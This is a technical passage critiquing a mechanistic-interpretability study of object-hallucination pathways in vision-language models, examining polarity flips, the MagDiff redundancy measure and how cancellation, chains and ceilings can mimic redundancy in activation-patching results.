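4. Separate the questions on which the model rightly answered "no" from those on which it hallucinated and answered "yes". Keep each sublayer whose effect differs between the two groups with a p-value below 0.05, after a correction for the number of tests, and a Cohen's d above 0.3 in magnitude. Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread within the groups.
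5. Assign sublayers with a positive d (a larger effect on right answers) to the visual grounding pathway, and those with a negative d to the hallucination pathway.
6. On 400 questions, restore all the sublayers of one pathway at once, and compare the joint effect with the sum of the single effects in each group.

The comparison in step 4 uses normalised effects. Write $\Delta$ for the logit difference. The indirect effect of a sublayer $C$ and the total effect of the picture are

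$$\text{IE}(C) = \Delta_{\text{patched}(C)} - \Delta_{\text{corrupt}}, \qquad \text{TE} = \Delta_{\text{clean}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupt}}.$$

Dividing IE by TE gives the share of the gap between the corrupted and clean runs that restoring one sublayer closes. On a mistake, the clean run favours the false answer, so TE is usually negative. If TE is −3 and restoring a sublayer changes the logit difference by −0.6, that sublayer recovers 20% of the mistake. The two pathways therefore differ in which kind of answer their sublayers help recover more, though a sublayer in either pathway may contribute to both kinds.

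Between 26 and 48 sublayers per model passed the tests. Grounding sublayers were mostly in the middle and late layers, and hallucination sublayers in the early layers and at the two ends of the network. Both pathways also appeared in every model when Liu and colleagues changed the threshold for d to 0.25 or 0.35.

### The interaction and MagDiff

For a pathway $\mathcal{P}$ with components $C_1, \dots, C_k$, Liu and colleagues calculate the joint effect and the interaction in the usual way, and add a measure they call MagDiff:

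$$\text{IE}(\mathcal{P}) = \Delta_{\text{patched}(\mathcal{P})} - \Delta_{\text{corrupt}},$$

$$\text{Interaction}(\mathcal{P}) = \text{IE}(\mathcal{P}) - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{IE}(C_i),$$

$$\text{MagDiff}(\mathcal{P}) = |\text{IE}(\mathcal{P})| - \sum_{i=1}^{k} |\text{IE}(C_i)|.$$

MagDiff computes the interaction from the absolute values of the effects, because the sign of the ordinary interaction depends on whether the effects are positive or negative. Suppose three components each have an effect of +1 on right answers, and restoring all three gives +1.2. The interaction is 1.2 − 3 = −1.8. If each has an effect of −1 on mistakes and the joint effect is −1.2, the interaction is −1.2 + 3 = +1.8, although the components overlap just as much. MagDiff is −1.8 in both cases. Liu and colleagues take a negative MagDiff as a sign of redundancy and a positive one as a sign of synergy.

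The same arithmetic explains why they analyse the two pathways separately. If one pathway had the positive effects in this example and the other had the negative ones, and their joint effects simply added up, the interaction over all six components would be −1.8 + 1.8 = 0, which would hide the overlap inside each pathway.

MagDiff is measured in logits, so it grows with the size of the effects. The ratio of the joint effect to the summed effects, both in absolute value, is easier to compare across models. In the example, this ratio is 1.2/3 = 0.4. A low ratio does not prove redundancy, since components that cancel or feed into one another can also lower the ratio.

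Once the single effects are known, the comparison takes little extra compute. Restoring a pathway's components jointly takes one extra run per question, however many components it has. Patching single sublayers on 1,000 questions took 2 to 18 hours per model on one GPU, and the pathway analysis on 400 questions added two or three hours.

### Low ratios and a change of sign

The 20 ratios, one for each combination of five models, two pathways and two groups of answers, range from 0.07 to 0.69, with a mean of 0.32. On average, restoring a whole pathway had about a third of the effect expected from the sum of its members' separate effects. The ratios were below 1 for both right answers and mistakes, so Liu and colleagues found no sign that redundant components start to depend on one another when the model hallucinates.

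The direction of the effects did change. The table gives the average indirect effect of a single sublayer, in logits. Positive values favour the true answer.

| Model | Grounding sublayers | Right answers | Mistakes | Hallucination sublayers | Right answers | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 14 | +1.59 | −1.08 | 12 | −0.53 | +0.01 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 18 | +0.51 | −0.31 | 30 | −0.01 | +0.22 |
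| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 11 | +0.13 | −0.07 | 20 | −0.05 | +0.06 |
| InternVL3-8B | 21 | +0.83 | −0.31 | 6 | −0.09 | −0.16 |
| InternVL3-14B | 29 | +0.67 | −0.28 | 16 | −0.46 | +0.09 |

In every model, the grounding average is positive on right answers and negative on mistakes. Most individual effects follow the same pattern, with 61 to 83% positive on right answers and 21 to 33% positive on mistakes. The drop from right answers to mistakes is large compared with the spread between questions (Cohen's d between −1.60 and −2.45). The models hallucinated on 13 to 16% of the questions used to find the pathways, so the averages for mistakes come from only about 50 to 64 questions per model.

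Liu and colleagues call this a polarity flip. They note that restoring a grounding sublayer moves the corrupted run towards the model's original answer, which on these questions is the hallucinated one. They argue that the visual evidence is neither missing nor weak. In their account, a bias learned from language leaves the redundant copies intact but changes what they encode, so the grounding pathway represents an answer that does not come from the picture.

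### What the polarity flip can establish

The flip comes partly from the score, which always measures movement towards the truth, while restoration moves the network towards its own clean state. When the clean run was wrong, restoring its activity should make the answer worse. The sign would stay the same if the score measured movement towards whichever answer the model gave. On that scale, the grounding sublayers of Qwen3-VL have an average effect of +1.59 on right answers and +1.08 on wrong ones.

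On a question about an absent object, the correct answer is "no" and a mistake is "yes". A component could play any of four roles, each with its own pair of signs, and the flip still rules out at least one of them.

| What restoring the component favours | Right answers | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| The truth, even when the model gets it wrong | + | + |
| The answer the model gave | + | − |
| "Yes", whatever the model answered | − | − |
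| The opposite of the answer the model gave | − | + |

In all five models, the grounding pathway's averages fall in the second row: when the model makes a mistake, most of the pathway's components support that mistake. The averages would fall in the first row if, as the pathways' names suggest, grounding components kept supporting the truth and hallucination components sometimes outweighed them.

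A second concern is that Liu and colleagues selected the sublayers on the same contrast between right and wrong answers. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes circular analysis, or double dipping, as using the same data first to choose what to test and then to test it. Liu and colleagues drew the 400 questions independently of the 1,000 used for selection, although they do not say that the two sets never overlap. Fresh questions protect against differences that arose by chance, but it is still unsurprising that sublayers chosen for a difference between right and wrong answers show that difference again.

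However, selection on normalised effects does not determine the signs in the table. Suppose the total effect is +4 on right answers and −3 on mistakes. A sublayer that recovers 30% of the effect on right answers and 20% of the effect on mistakes has raw effects of +1.2 and −0.6. Another might recover 30% and −10%, giving raw effects of +1.2 and +0.3. Both qualify for the grounding pathway, but only the first has effects of opposite sign. The selection guarantees a contrast between right answers and mistakes, but not a change of sign. In the data, grounding sublayers usually behave like the first example.

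The hallucination pathway offers some evidence that the flip is specific to grounding. If the choice of score fully explained the flip, one might expect every pathway to flip in the same way, but Liu and colleagues report no consistent flip in this one. In four of the five models, however, their average for the pathway is negative on right answers and slightly positive on mistakes, which matches the fourth row. Only InternVL3-8B shows the steady push towards "yes" that the pathway's name implies. The pattern is tentative because several of these averages are close to zero, and for Qwen3-VL and InternVL3-8B the published effect size has the opposite sign to the change in the published averages. It does resemble the negative name movers in GPT-2 small and the late MLP sublayers in the Hydra effect, which also work against the model's preferred answer.

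The language-bias explanation has a different problem. The corrupted run changes only the picture, so a bias that came from the question alone would operate in both runs, and restoring clean activity would add little to it. Yet restoring grounding sublayers does push the model towards "yes", so something in the picture must contribute to the mistake. The model may have misread a shape, or it may have recognised a table correctly and inferred a chair. The adversarial questions encourage the second kind of error, which does involve a learned association, but one triggered by the picture. The polarity flip is compatible with either error.

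How strongly the signs must change also depends on where the corrupted run starts. A model that answers "no" to everything scores 50% on a balanced benchmark, so chance-level accuracy does not show that the noise left the model neutral. In *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, Yin, Si and Wang (2025) found that an older model, LLaVA-v1.5-7B, answered "yes" less often when they added noise to the pictures. Its share of "yes" answers fell from 39.2% to 28.2% on one set of questions and from 54.0% to 41.3% on another. They explain that a model reports fewer objects when it gets less information from a picture. If noise had the same effect in Liu and colleagues' experiment, the corrupted run would already favour the correct answer on most questions about absent objects. When the model's original answer was wrong, restoring the picture's influence would then have to lower the score. Liu and colleagues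 do not give the total effect for each group, which would show how much of the sign change this explains.

Similar problems arise in text models when an analyst splits examples by outcome. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) told the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions without using a particular word, usually the obvious answer. Rana then replaced the running sum at one position in the late layers with its value from a run without the prohibition. The probability of the forbidden word rose by up to 0.38 where the model had avoided the word, and fell by up to 0.15 where it had used it. After the last layer, this replacement reproduces the other run's prediction, so the sign of the change only shows which run gave the word a higher probability. Rana also notes that part of the gap between successes and failures follows from the definition of failure, which requires the forbidden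 word to be likely.

Two of Rana's precautions would also help with pictures. Rana compared obedient and disobedient answers for which the forbidden word was equally likely without the prohibition, which removes differences that existed beforehand. Rana also checked how often each sign of failure occurred among successes. The model paid more attention to the forbidden word than to the words "Do not" in 90% of failures but also in 93% of successes, so this pattern does not distinguish the two. For hallucination, an analyst could match right and wrong answers on the model's confidence and report effects relative to both the true answer and the answer given.

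Some of the apparent mistakes may come from wrong labels. When Neuhaus and Hein rechecked the photographs, they found that 2.2% of the "no" labels in the adversarial version were wrong and another 7.3% were ambiguous. The annotators had missed people in the background, for example. If a model answered "yes" to all the wrongly labelled questions, they would make up 14 to 17% of its hallucinations at the rates above. On those questions, a grounding component that favours "yes" pushes the model towards the correct answer. In *SpecLook* (2026), POPE graded 234 of a vision system's single-look answers as wrong, but corrected labels make 137 of them right and exclude 41 as ambiguous. The share of wrongly graded answers is probably lower among Liu and colleagues' mistakes, because the 234 come from the whole benchmark, including questions about present objects, whose labels are much worse. Label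 errors on this scale could exaggerate the flip but could hardly create it in all five models.

### Turning the pathways down

To test whether the pathways affect behaviour, Liu and colleagues multiplied the outputs of the hallucination sublayers by a fixed factor during normal use, with the picture intact. They chose the factor using 100 questions and report results for another 400. In LLaVA, halving the outputs of all 30 hallucination sublayers lowered accuracy by 9 points, so they used only the ten with the strongest effects. The last column below is calculated here from their reported figures, using the fact that half of the questions are about objects that are present.

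| Model | Intervention | Absent objects reported | Accuracy | Present objects recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | All 12 reduced to 25% | 8.4% → 4.0% | 88.2% → 87.2% | 84.8% → 78.4% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | Top 10 reduced to 50% | 5.0% → 3.0% | 88.5% → 88.5% | 82.0% → 80.0% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | All 20 reduced to 50% | 18.4% → 4.4% | 84.8% → 84.6% | 88.0% → 73.6% |
| InternVL3-8B | All 6 reduced to 50% | 15.6% → 5.6% | 88.4% → 86.4% | 92.4% → 78.4% |
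| InternVL3-14B | All 16 reduced to 50% | 15.5% → 9.0% | 88.0% → 87.8% | 91.5% → 84.5% |

Hallucination fell by 40 to 76%, and accuracy fell by no more than 2 percentage points. The results for three models probably include the questions used to choose the factor. Llama 3.2's accuracy of 84.6% is exactly 423 correct answers out of 500, and no whole number of correct answers out of 400 would give that figure. The figures for Qwen3-VL and InternVL3-8B also fit 500 questions.

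As a control, Liu and colleagues applied the same factor to an equal number of randomly chosen sublayers. Hallucination rose by an average of 1.1 points in Qwen3-VL, 7.2 in Llama 3.2 and 0.7 in InternVL3-8B over five random draws. The reduction therefore depends on which sublayers the experimenter turns down.

It is less clear whether the models became better at telling present objects from absent ones. In Llama 3.2, reports of absent objects fell from 46 to 11, but the number of present objects it missed rose from 30 to 66. These changes nearly cancel, so they don't show up in the accuracy figure. In the other models too, recognition of present objects fell by at least as many points as hallucination did. Liu and colleagues treat such a loss as over-correction when they compare their method with one that adds a fixed direction to the outputs of selected attention heads. They rejected the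 strongest setting of that method in InternVL3-8B because it lowered recognition of present objects from 94% to 78%. Turning down the hallucination pathway in the same model lowered recognition from 92.4% to 78.4%.

Yin and colleagues showed that a general shift towards one answer can look like a reduction in hallucination. They took LLaVA-v1.5-7B, which answered "no" too often on one version of POPE, and changed its answer to "yes" whenever the two were nearly tied. Accuracy rose from 87.1% to 89.6%, compared with 88.6% for a published method for reducing hallucination. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the shift is towards "no". A direct check would raise the intact model's threshold for answering "yes" until it gave as many "yes" answers as the altered model, and then compare the two models' errors. The random control cannot replace this check, because altering random sublayers need not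 shift the model towards either answer.

Tests on AMBER, a second benchmark, give some evidence against a uniform shift towards "no". With the same settings, hallucinations about relations between objects fell by 36 to 47% in three of the five models. Hallucinations about attributes such as colour fell noticeably in only two models and changed little or not at all in the other three. The correct answer to every AMBER question in these tests is "no", so a general preference for "no" would look like an improvement, but it should have reduced both kinds of hallucination.

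Liu and colleagues then turned down the grounding pathway, testing each model on 100 questions. Removing the pathway's output entirely lowered accuracy to 50 or 51% in all five models. They contrast this with the small drop from turning down the hallucination pathway, and conclude that the two pathways have different functions. The comparison is uneven, because they removed one pathway completely and left the other with a quarter or half of its output. Four of the five models also answered "no" to every question once the grounding pathway was removed, which eliminated hallucination as well. A control that completely removed randomly chosen components would make the result easier to interpret. In Qwen3-VL and InternVL3-14B, for example, the grounding pathway includes the first MLP sublayer, and losing it could disrupt everything downstream.

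Halving the grounding pathway's output gives a fairer comparison. It changed accuracy by no more than 2 points in any model. In InternVL3-14B, hallucination fell from 20% to 8% (from 10 to 4 of the 50 questions about absent objects), while accuracy rose by 2 points. On this small sample, turning down the grounding pathway reduced hallucination at least as much as turning down the other pathway. With a quarter of the output left, accuracy was still 88% in Qwen3-VL but had fallen to 60% in Llama 3.2 and 52% in InternVL3-14B. Liu and colleagues see the tolerance for halving as further evidence of redundancy, since overlapping components could still deliver enough signal together, but accuracy is too coarse a measure to confirm this.

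### A check with the logit lens

The logit lens gets a provisional answer from the middle of a network by applying the model's final conversion to the running sum after each layer. The change across a layer shows how that layer moves the answer, without any noise or restoration. Liu and colleagues used the logit lens on 200 questions per model. They expected layers in the grounding pathway to raise the true answer's score when the model was right and lower it when the model was wrong. They expected layers in the hallucination pathway to do the reverse.

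On mistakes, the two kinds of layer differed significantly in the expected direction in four models, with a Cohen's d between −0.65 and −1.25. In InternVL3-8B, for example, grounding layers changed the logit difference by an average of +0.93 per layer on right answers and −0.43 on mistakes, while hallucination layers changed it by −1.00 and +0.10. Noisy pictures therefore can't be the only cause of this change of sign. But the logit lens uses the same score, so layers that build up the model's answer will again look helpful when that answer is right and harmful when it is wrong.

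Llama 3.2 is the exception. Its grounding layers had an average effect of −0.14 on right answers and +0.23 on mistakes, the opposite of the prediction, and on mistakes they did not differ significantly from the hallucination layers. Liu and colleagues suggest that the provisional answers do not form a single progression because the model's special layers for reading the picture are interleaved with the ordinary ones. Turning the pathway down reduced hallucinations most in Llama 3.2, so the logit lens did not predict where the intervention would have the largest effect.

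## Telling redundancy from effects that cancel

The low ratios that Liu and colleagues interpret as redundancy can also arise without any interaction, if some components of a pathway push towards the right answer and others push away from it. Their pathways probably contain both kinds of component, because they did not sort the sublayers by the sign of their effects.

### MagDiff when nothing interacts

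Let $x_1, \dots, x_k$ be the single effects of a pathway's components on one question. If the components are purely additive, the joint effect equals $\sum x_i$ and the interaction is zero. MagDiff is then

$$\Big|\sum_i x_i\Big| - \sum_i |x_i| \;\le\; 0,$$

by the triangle inequality, according to which the absolute value of a sum never exceeds the sum of the absolute values. To find when it is strictly negative, write $S_+$ for the total of the positive effects and $S_-$ for the total size of the negative ones:

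$$|S_+ - S_-| - (S_+ + S_-) = -2\min(S_+, S_-).$$

This is zero only if one of the two totals is zero. If a pathway contains effects of both signs, MagDiff is negative.

If two components have effects of +1 and −1 and a joint effect of 0, their interaction is 0 − 0 = 0, but their MagDiff is 0 − 2 = −2. The IOI circuit contains similar pairs. In the restoration scores of Vaidyanathan and colleagues, name mover 9.9 has an effect of +2.575 and negative name mover 10.7 has an effect of −1.614. If these effects added, MagDiff would be −3.23 and the ratio of the joint effect to the summed magnitudes would be 0.23, which is lower than most of the ratios in the vision-language models.

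Cancellation can hide synergy. If the single effects are +3 and −1 and the joint effect is +3, the joint effect exceeds the sum by 1. But MagDiff is 3 − 4 = −1, which Liu and colleagues would count as redundancy.

They use a one-sample t-test to check whether the average MagDiff differs from zero. Zero is the wrong null hypothesis because additive components with mixed signs have a negative average MagDiff even though they don't interact. More data makes this false sign of interaction look more significant. With an average of −2 and a standard deviation of 4, the t statistic is −5 for 100 questions and −10 for 400.

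### How much cancellation could explain

The published figures allow a rough check. Suppose that all the effects in a pathway have the same size and that a share $f$ of them is positive. Additive components then give a ratio of

$$\frac{|f - (1-f)|}{f + (1-f)} = |2f - 1|.$$

For the grounding pathway of Qwen3-VL on right answers, $f$ is 0.83, so the predicted ratio is 0.66. Liu and colleagues report the observed ratios in the table. The predicted ratios are calculated here from the shares they report.

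| Model | Pathway | Right answers: predicted | Observed | Mistakes: predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Grounding | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | Grounding | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | Grounding | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| InternVL3-8B | Grounding | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| InternVL3-14B | Grounding | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
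| Qwen3-VL-8B | Hallucination | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0.41 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | Hallucination | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | Hallucination | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| InternVL3-8B | Hallucination | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| InternVL3-14B | Hallucination | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

For correct answers, cancellation alone predicts the grounding ratios of LLaVA and Llama 3.2 almost exactly. In the other three models, the observed ratio is lower than predicted, so the components may really interact. For incorrect answers, four of the five grounding ratios are lower than predicted. In the hallucination pathway, seven of the ten ratios are higher than predicted, so those seven are not evidence of redundancy beyond what cancellation would produce.

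Over all 20 comparisons, the predicted and observed ratios both average 0.33. The match is partly luck, since the correlation between individual predictions and observations is about −0.2. The rule shows that cancellation is large enough to produce ratios of this size, but not how much cancellation contributes to any particular ratio.

One reason is that real effects differ in size. For cancellation alone to explain the ratio of 0.37 in Qwen3-VL, the average negative effect would have to be about 2.2 times as large as the average positive one. The factor would have to be 1.6 in InternVL3-14B and 1.3 in InternVL3-8B. Such differences are possible among sublayers from all depths of a network. The average absolute effect would show whether cancellation explains the ratios, but Liu and colleagues report only the average signed effect.

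The shares also pool signs over many questions. A share of one half could mean that half the components are positive on every question, which gives an additive ratio of 0, or that all of them are positive on half the questions and negative on the rest, which gives a ratio of 1. Pooling can therefore only lower the predicted ratio. For example, if the signs were independent coin flips, the pooled share would predict a ratio of 0, but the average ratio would be 0.23 for 12 equally strong components and 0.20 for 16. Because the true additive ratio may be higher than predicted, even the close matches for LLaVA and Llama 3.2 do not rule out some overlap.

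The size of the effects gives a second hint. Qwen3-VL has 14 grounding sublayers with an average effect of +1.59 on right answers, so if the effects added up, their joint effect would be about 22 logits. Starting from a neutral corrupted run, that would mean odds of billions to one on a yes-or-no answer. The sums are 17 logits for InternVL3-8B and 19 for InternVL3-14B, but 9 for LLaVA and only 1.4 for Llama 3.2. The three models with implausibly large sums are also the three whose ratios on right answers are lower than cancellation predicts, so their joint effects probably fall short of the signed sums.

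In Liu and colleagues' full results, the change in MagDiff between right answers and mistakes is negative for the grounding pathway in all five models, with a Cohen's d of −0.25, −0.13, −0.45, −0.88 and −0.92. The last three are statistically significant, and the last two are large by the usual conventions. Only the hallucination pathway has mixed signs. The paper's description of the change as small and inconsistent in sign for both pathways therefore also needs correcting.

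If the subtraction follows the same order as for the average effects, the grounding pathway's shortfall is larger on mistakes. This doesn't necessarily mean more redundancy, because MagDiff grows with the size of the effects and the ratios barely change (averaging 0.31 on right answers and 0.29 on mistakes). A larger shortfall is also hard to reconcile with the average effects, which are smaller on mistakes in every model. Either opposing effects are larger on mistakes, or the subtraction uses the opposite order.

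### Components that feed one another

A joint effect below the signed sum of the single effects shows that the components interact, but they may not be copies. When one sublayer feeds another, restoring each one separately counts the same signal twice. A pure chain of three components therefore has a ratio of 1/3 under restoration, the same as three copies.

The pathways in the vision-language models have many opportunities for earlier sublayers to influence later ones. For example, the three strongest grounding sublayers in Qwen3-VL are the MLP sublayers of layers 0, 23 and 33. In Llama 3.2, they come from layers 1, 3 and 12.

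Ablation can distinguish copies from chains because the joint effect exceeds the sum of the single effects for copies and falls short of it for chains, as the table of four wirings showed. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found the chain pattern between the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small and the nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads that supply them. In all 36 pairs, ablating both heads did less damage than the sum of the single ablations, by between 0.004 and 0.503 logits. An analyst who treated any shortfall as redundancy would mistake these pairs for backups, even though one head in each pair is known to supply the other.

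The same study contains a larger shortfall with another cause. Ablating the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, and ablating the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44. Ablating all 144 lowered it by only 3.68, which is 2.52 less than the sum before rounding, a ratio of 0.59. Each group's ablation lowered the logit difference, so cancellation between the two effects cannot explain the shortfall. The effect of the 118 heads depends on the circuit, and they are not copies of it. They help when the circuit is intact but push the model towards the wrong name when it is ablated, so ablating them as well raises the logit difference by 1.08.

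### Ceilings

A low ratio can also arise because the first restoration leaves little for the second to recover. Suppose the total effect of the picture is 4 logits and restoring either of two components alone recovers 3. If restoring both recovers all 4, the interaction is 4 − 6 = −2 and the ratio is 0.67. The two components might carry the same evidence, or they might carry different evidence, such as the legs and the back of a chair, that a later layer combines with diminishing returns.

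Running the experiment in both directions does not distinguish copies from a ceiling on the output. If neither component feeds the other, the interaction changes sign between restoration and ablation in both cases. The OR gate itself has a ceiling, since its output stops rising after the first input arrives. The joint effect can show that one component can substitute for another in producing this output, but determining whether they carry the same information requires a separate test.

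The total effect helps to distinguish overlap from a ceiling on the score. If two restorations each recover 1 of 4 logits, and together still recover only 1, overlap is a better explanation, because 3 logits were left to recover. A ceiling becomes a plausible explanation when the single effects add up to more than the total effect. This limit may be only approximate, because restoring only the helpful components can push the score past its clean value. Without the total effects for the vision-language models, their ratios could reflect ceilings as well as overlap.

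### Similar ratios in a single-cell model

*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) reports ratios below 1 for Geneformer, an 18-layer transformer trained on the gene activity of about 100 million individual cells. Kendiukhov ablated features instead of components, setting them to zero singly and in combination, and measured how features in the last layer changed. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained on the running sum, which rewrites each vector as a combination of 32 features chosen from 4,608. Many of these features correspond to a biological process such as cell division.

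For 20 pairs of features linked to the same process, the median ratio of joint to summed effects was 0.74. For seven such triplets, the average was 0.59, and one triplet that mixed DNA repair with cell division had a ratio of 0.56. Across 5,000 affected target features in the triplet tests, the joint effect was below the sum in 94.1% of cases and above it in 0.14%. Kendiukhov concludes that redundancy increases as more features are removed and that synergy is absent.

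The use of ablation suggests a different reading, because ablating redundant copies together produces an effect above the sum of their separate effects. Simple backups should therefore appear in the 0.14%. A joint effect below the sum suggests dependence. Each triplet took one feature from each of layers 0, 5 and 11, so the earlier features could feed the later ones. There may also be a floor, because a target feature that has already dropped to zero has little room to fall further.

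Like MagDiff, the ratio uses absolute values and can be distorted when two effects have opposite signs and cancel. In a companion study of the same model, *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), 80.1% of the significant effects had the same sign. If each effect in a pair independently had that sign 80.1% of the time, the two would have opposite signs for about a third of the targets.

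A third problem lies in the unit of measurement. Kendiukhov measures effects with Cohen's d, the average change divided by a standard deviation. The companion study describes a procedure that tracks the variance of the changes across cells. If the standard deviation comes from that variance, d does not add up even when the changes do. Suppose two features cause changes with the same average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, independent across cells. Their joint change has an average of $2\mu$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, so

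$$\frac{d_{AB}}{d_A + d_B} = \frac{2\mu/(\sqrt{2}\,\sigma)}{2\mu/\sigma} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.71.$$

For three features the ratio is $1/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.58$. These values are close to the published 0.74 and 0.59, so most of the apparent deepening could come from the choice of unit. However, in several triplets the third feature added almost nothing once the first two were removed, with medians as low as 0.006, which suggests a real interaction. Additive effects would produce this result only if the third feature had little effect on its own.

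### A signed comparison with an additive null

A better summary keeps the signs and uses the interaction $I_s$, the difference in logits between the joint effect and the signed sum of the single effects on question $s$. If the components are additive, $I_s$ is zero on every question, whatever the mixture of signs, so a t-test against zero now tests the right hypothesis. The single and joint restorations should use the same random noise in the corrupted picture, so that differences between noise samples are not mistaken for interactions.

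Multiplying $I_s$ by the sign of the total effect on each question makes right answers and mistakes comparable, as MagDiff was meant to do, but without taking absolute values of the components. A negative average then means that restoring the pathway recovers less than the sum of the single effects. It also helps to plot the joint effect against the signed sum, with one point per question, because the points for an additive pathway lie on the diagonal. For restoration, all of this needs only the measurements that Liu and colleagues already made.

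The table applies the comparison to two-component examples, with effects in logits. The last column requires a second set of runs, with ablation.

| Case | Single effects, restoring | Joint effect | MagDiff | Interaction, restoring | Interaction, ablating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies | +1, +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Chain | +1, +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Opposing effects that add | +1, −1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
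| Opposing effects with synergy | +3, −1 | +3 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Ceiling at 4 | +3, +3 | +4 | −2 | −2 | +2 |

MagDiff is negative in all five cases. The two signed interactions distinguish the cases, except for copies and ceilings, which have the same signs. Telling those two apart requires a comparison with the total effect.

A single number for a whole group can still conceal a mixture of overlap and dependence. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, propose three numbers for each component instead. Let $g(i \mid C)$ be the gain from adding component $i$ when the set $C$ is already present. They define gain as a fall in prediction error, but the recovered logit difference works in the same way:

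$$U_i = \min_C g(i \mid C), \qquad R_i = g(i \mid \varnothing) - U_i, \qquad S_i = \max_C g(i \mid C) - g(i \mid \varnothing).$$

$U$ is the component's unique contribution, which remains even in the least favourable context. $R$ (redundancy) is how much of the component's solo gain others can make unnecessary, and $S$ (synergy) is how much they can add to it. Written as $(U, R, S)$, the profile is (0, 1, 0) for each of two copies and (0, 0, 1) for each member of an AND pair. Additive components with effects of +1 and −1 have the profiles (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0), so cancellation no longer counts as redundancy. The profile still doesn't distinguish a chain from a pair of copies.

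These profiles need a careful null hypothesis too. $R$ and $S$ can never be negative, because the empty set is one of the contexts, so noise alone pushes them above zero. The profiles also take a lot of compute, since the number of contexts doubles with each added component. Aghilar and colleagues could test all 1,024 subsets of ten heads in the IOI circuit, but the 29 grounding sublayers of InternVL3-14B have more than 500 million subsets.

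## Breaking a group effect into pairs and larger subsets

The signed interaction of a whole pathway combines the interactions among all its members, so overlap between some components can offset dependence between others. To find out which members interact, an analyst has to ablate smaller combinations and compare the results.

### The interaction of a pair

Let $\Delta(K)$ again be the logit difference after ablating the components in $K$, and let $J(K) = \Delta(\varnothing) - \Delta(K)$ be their joint effect. For a single component, $J(A)$ is the ordinary effect $E(A)$. The interaction of two components is

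$$I(A,B) = J(A,B) - J(A) - J(B) = E(B \mid A) - E(B).$$

The two forms are equivalent because $J(A,B) - J(A)$ is the effect of ablating B after A. A pair's interaction is therefore the change in B's effect when A is ablated first or, by symmetry, the change in A's effect when B is ablated first. If both components support the behaviour, a positive value means that each matters more without the other (overlap), and a negative value means that each matters less (dependence).

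Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured such interactions on the Greater-Than task, in which GPT-2 small completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The score is the average logit of the endings above 32 minus the average logit of the others. They ablated an early MLP sublayer by replacing its output with its average output over sentences whose starting year ends in 01.

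Ablating MLP1, the MLP sublayer of layer 1, lowers the score by 0.374, and ablating MLP2 lowers it by 0.517. Ablating both lowers it by 1.107, so their interaction is 1.107 − 0.374 − 0.517 = +0.216. Once MLP1 has gone, losing MLP2 costs 0.733 instead of 0.517. The two sublayers overlap, although each also does measurable work of its own. The interactions of all six pairs are:

| | MLP1 | MLP2 | MLP3 |
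|---|---|---|---|
| MLP0 | −0.286 | −0.391 | −0.361 |
| MLP1 | | +0.216 | −0.039 |
| MLP2 | | | +0.134 |

The original study described this circuit as a chain in which each MLP relies on the earlier ones, except that MLP2 does not rely on MLP1. A pure chain gives negative interactions under ablation, and MLP0 fits this pattern. However, the interaction between MLP2 and MLP3 is positive, even though MLP3 relies on MLP2. Two components can overlap while one also feeds the other, and the interaction measures only the net effect. The original study did not ablate combinations, so there are no earlier measurements of these pairs to compare with.

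### Supply and harm in the IOI circuit

The 36 negative pairs in the IOI circuit follow the same chain pattern. Each consists of an S-inhibition head and a head that feeds into it. The largest interaction, −0.503, is between S-inhibition head 8.6 and induction head 5.5. Ablating 5.5 lowers the logit difference by 1.08 in the intact model but by only 0.58 when 8.6 is already ablated, because much of 5.5's signal reaches the output through 8.6.

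Vaidyanathan and colleagues also paired the four S-inhibition heads with the two negative name movers, which lower the score of the correct name. All eight interactions are positive, between +0.112 and +0.630. An analyst who took every positive value as a sign of backup would conclude that these heads can replace each other.

The single effects show that negative name mover 10.7 is not a backup for 8.6. A backup's effect would start near zero and become clearly positive after the removal of 8.6. The effect of 10.7 starts at −1.25, so ablating it raises the logit difference by 1.25. Removing 8.6 changes that effect to −0.62. The interaction is positive because the effect rises, but the head still lowers the logit difference, by about half as much as before. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call this pattern conditional harm, meaning that the negative name movers lower the logit difference by the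 full amount only while the S-inhibition heads are working.

The same kind of dependence can therefore produce an interaction of either sign. In both sets of pairs, removing one head moves the effect of the head that depends on it towards zero. This is a decrease if the dependent head is helpful, so the interaction is negative, and an increase if it is harmful, so the interaction is positive. Reporting both $E(B)$ and $E(B \mid A)$ avoids the confusion by showing whether an effect shrank, grew or changed sign.

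Aghilar and colleagues mapped the pairs among 26 candidate heads for the same task. Their scores follow the restoration convention, in which overlap is negative. Negative name movers paired with S-inhibition heads average −0.877, which they label redundancy. The two studies agree on the direction of the interaction but interpret it differently, and the single effects support conditional harm rather than redundancy.

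### A term for every subset

With three components, the pairs may not account for the whole joint effect. The remainder is a three-way interaction:

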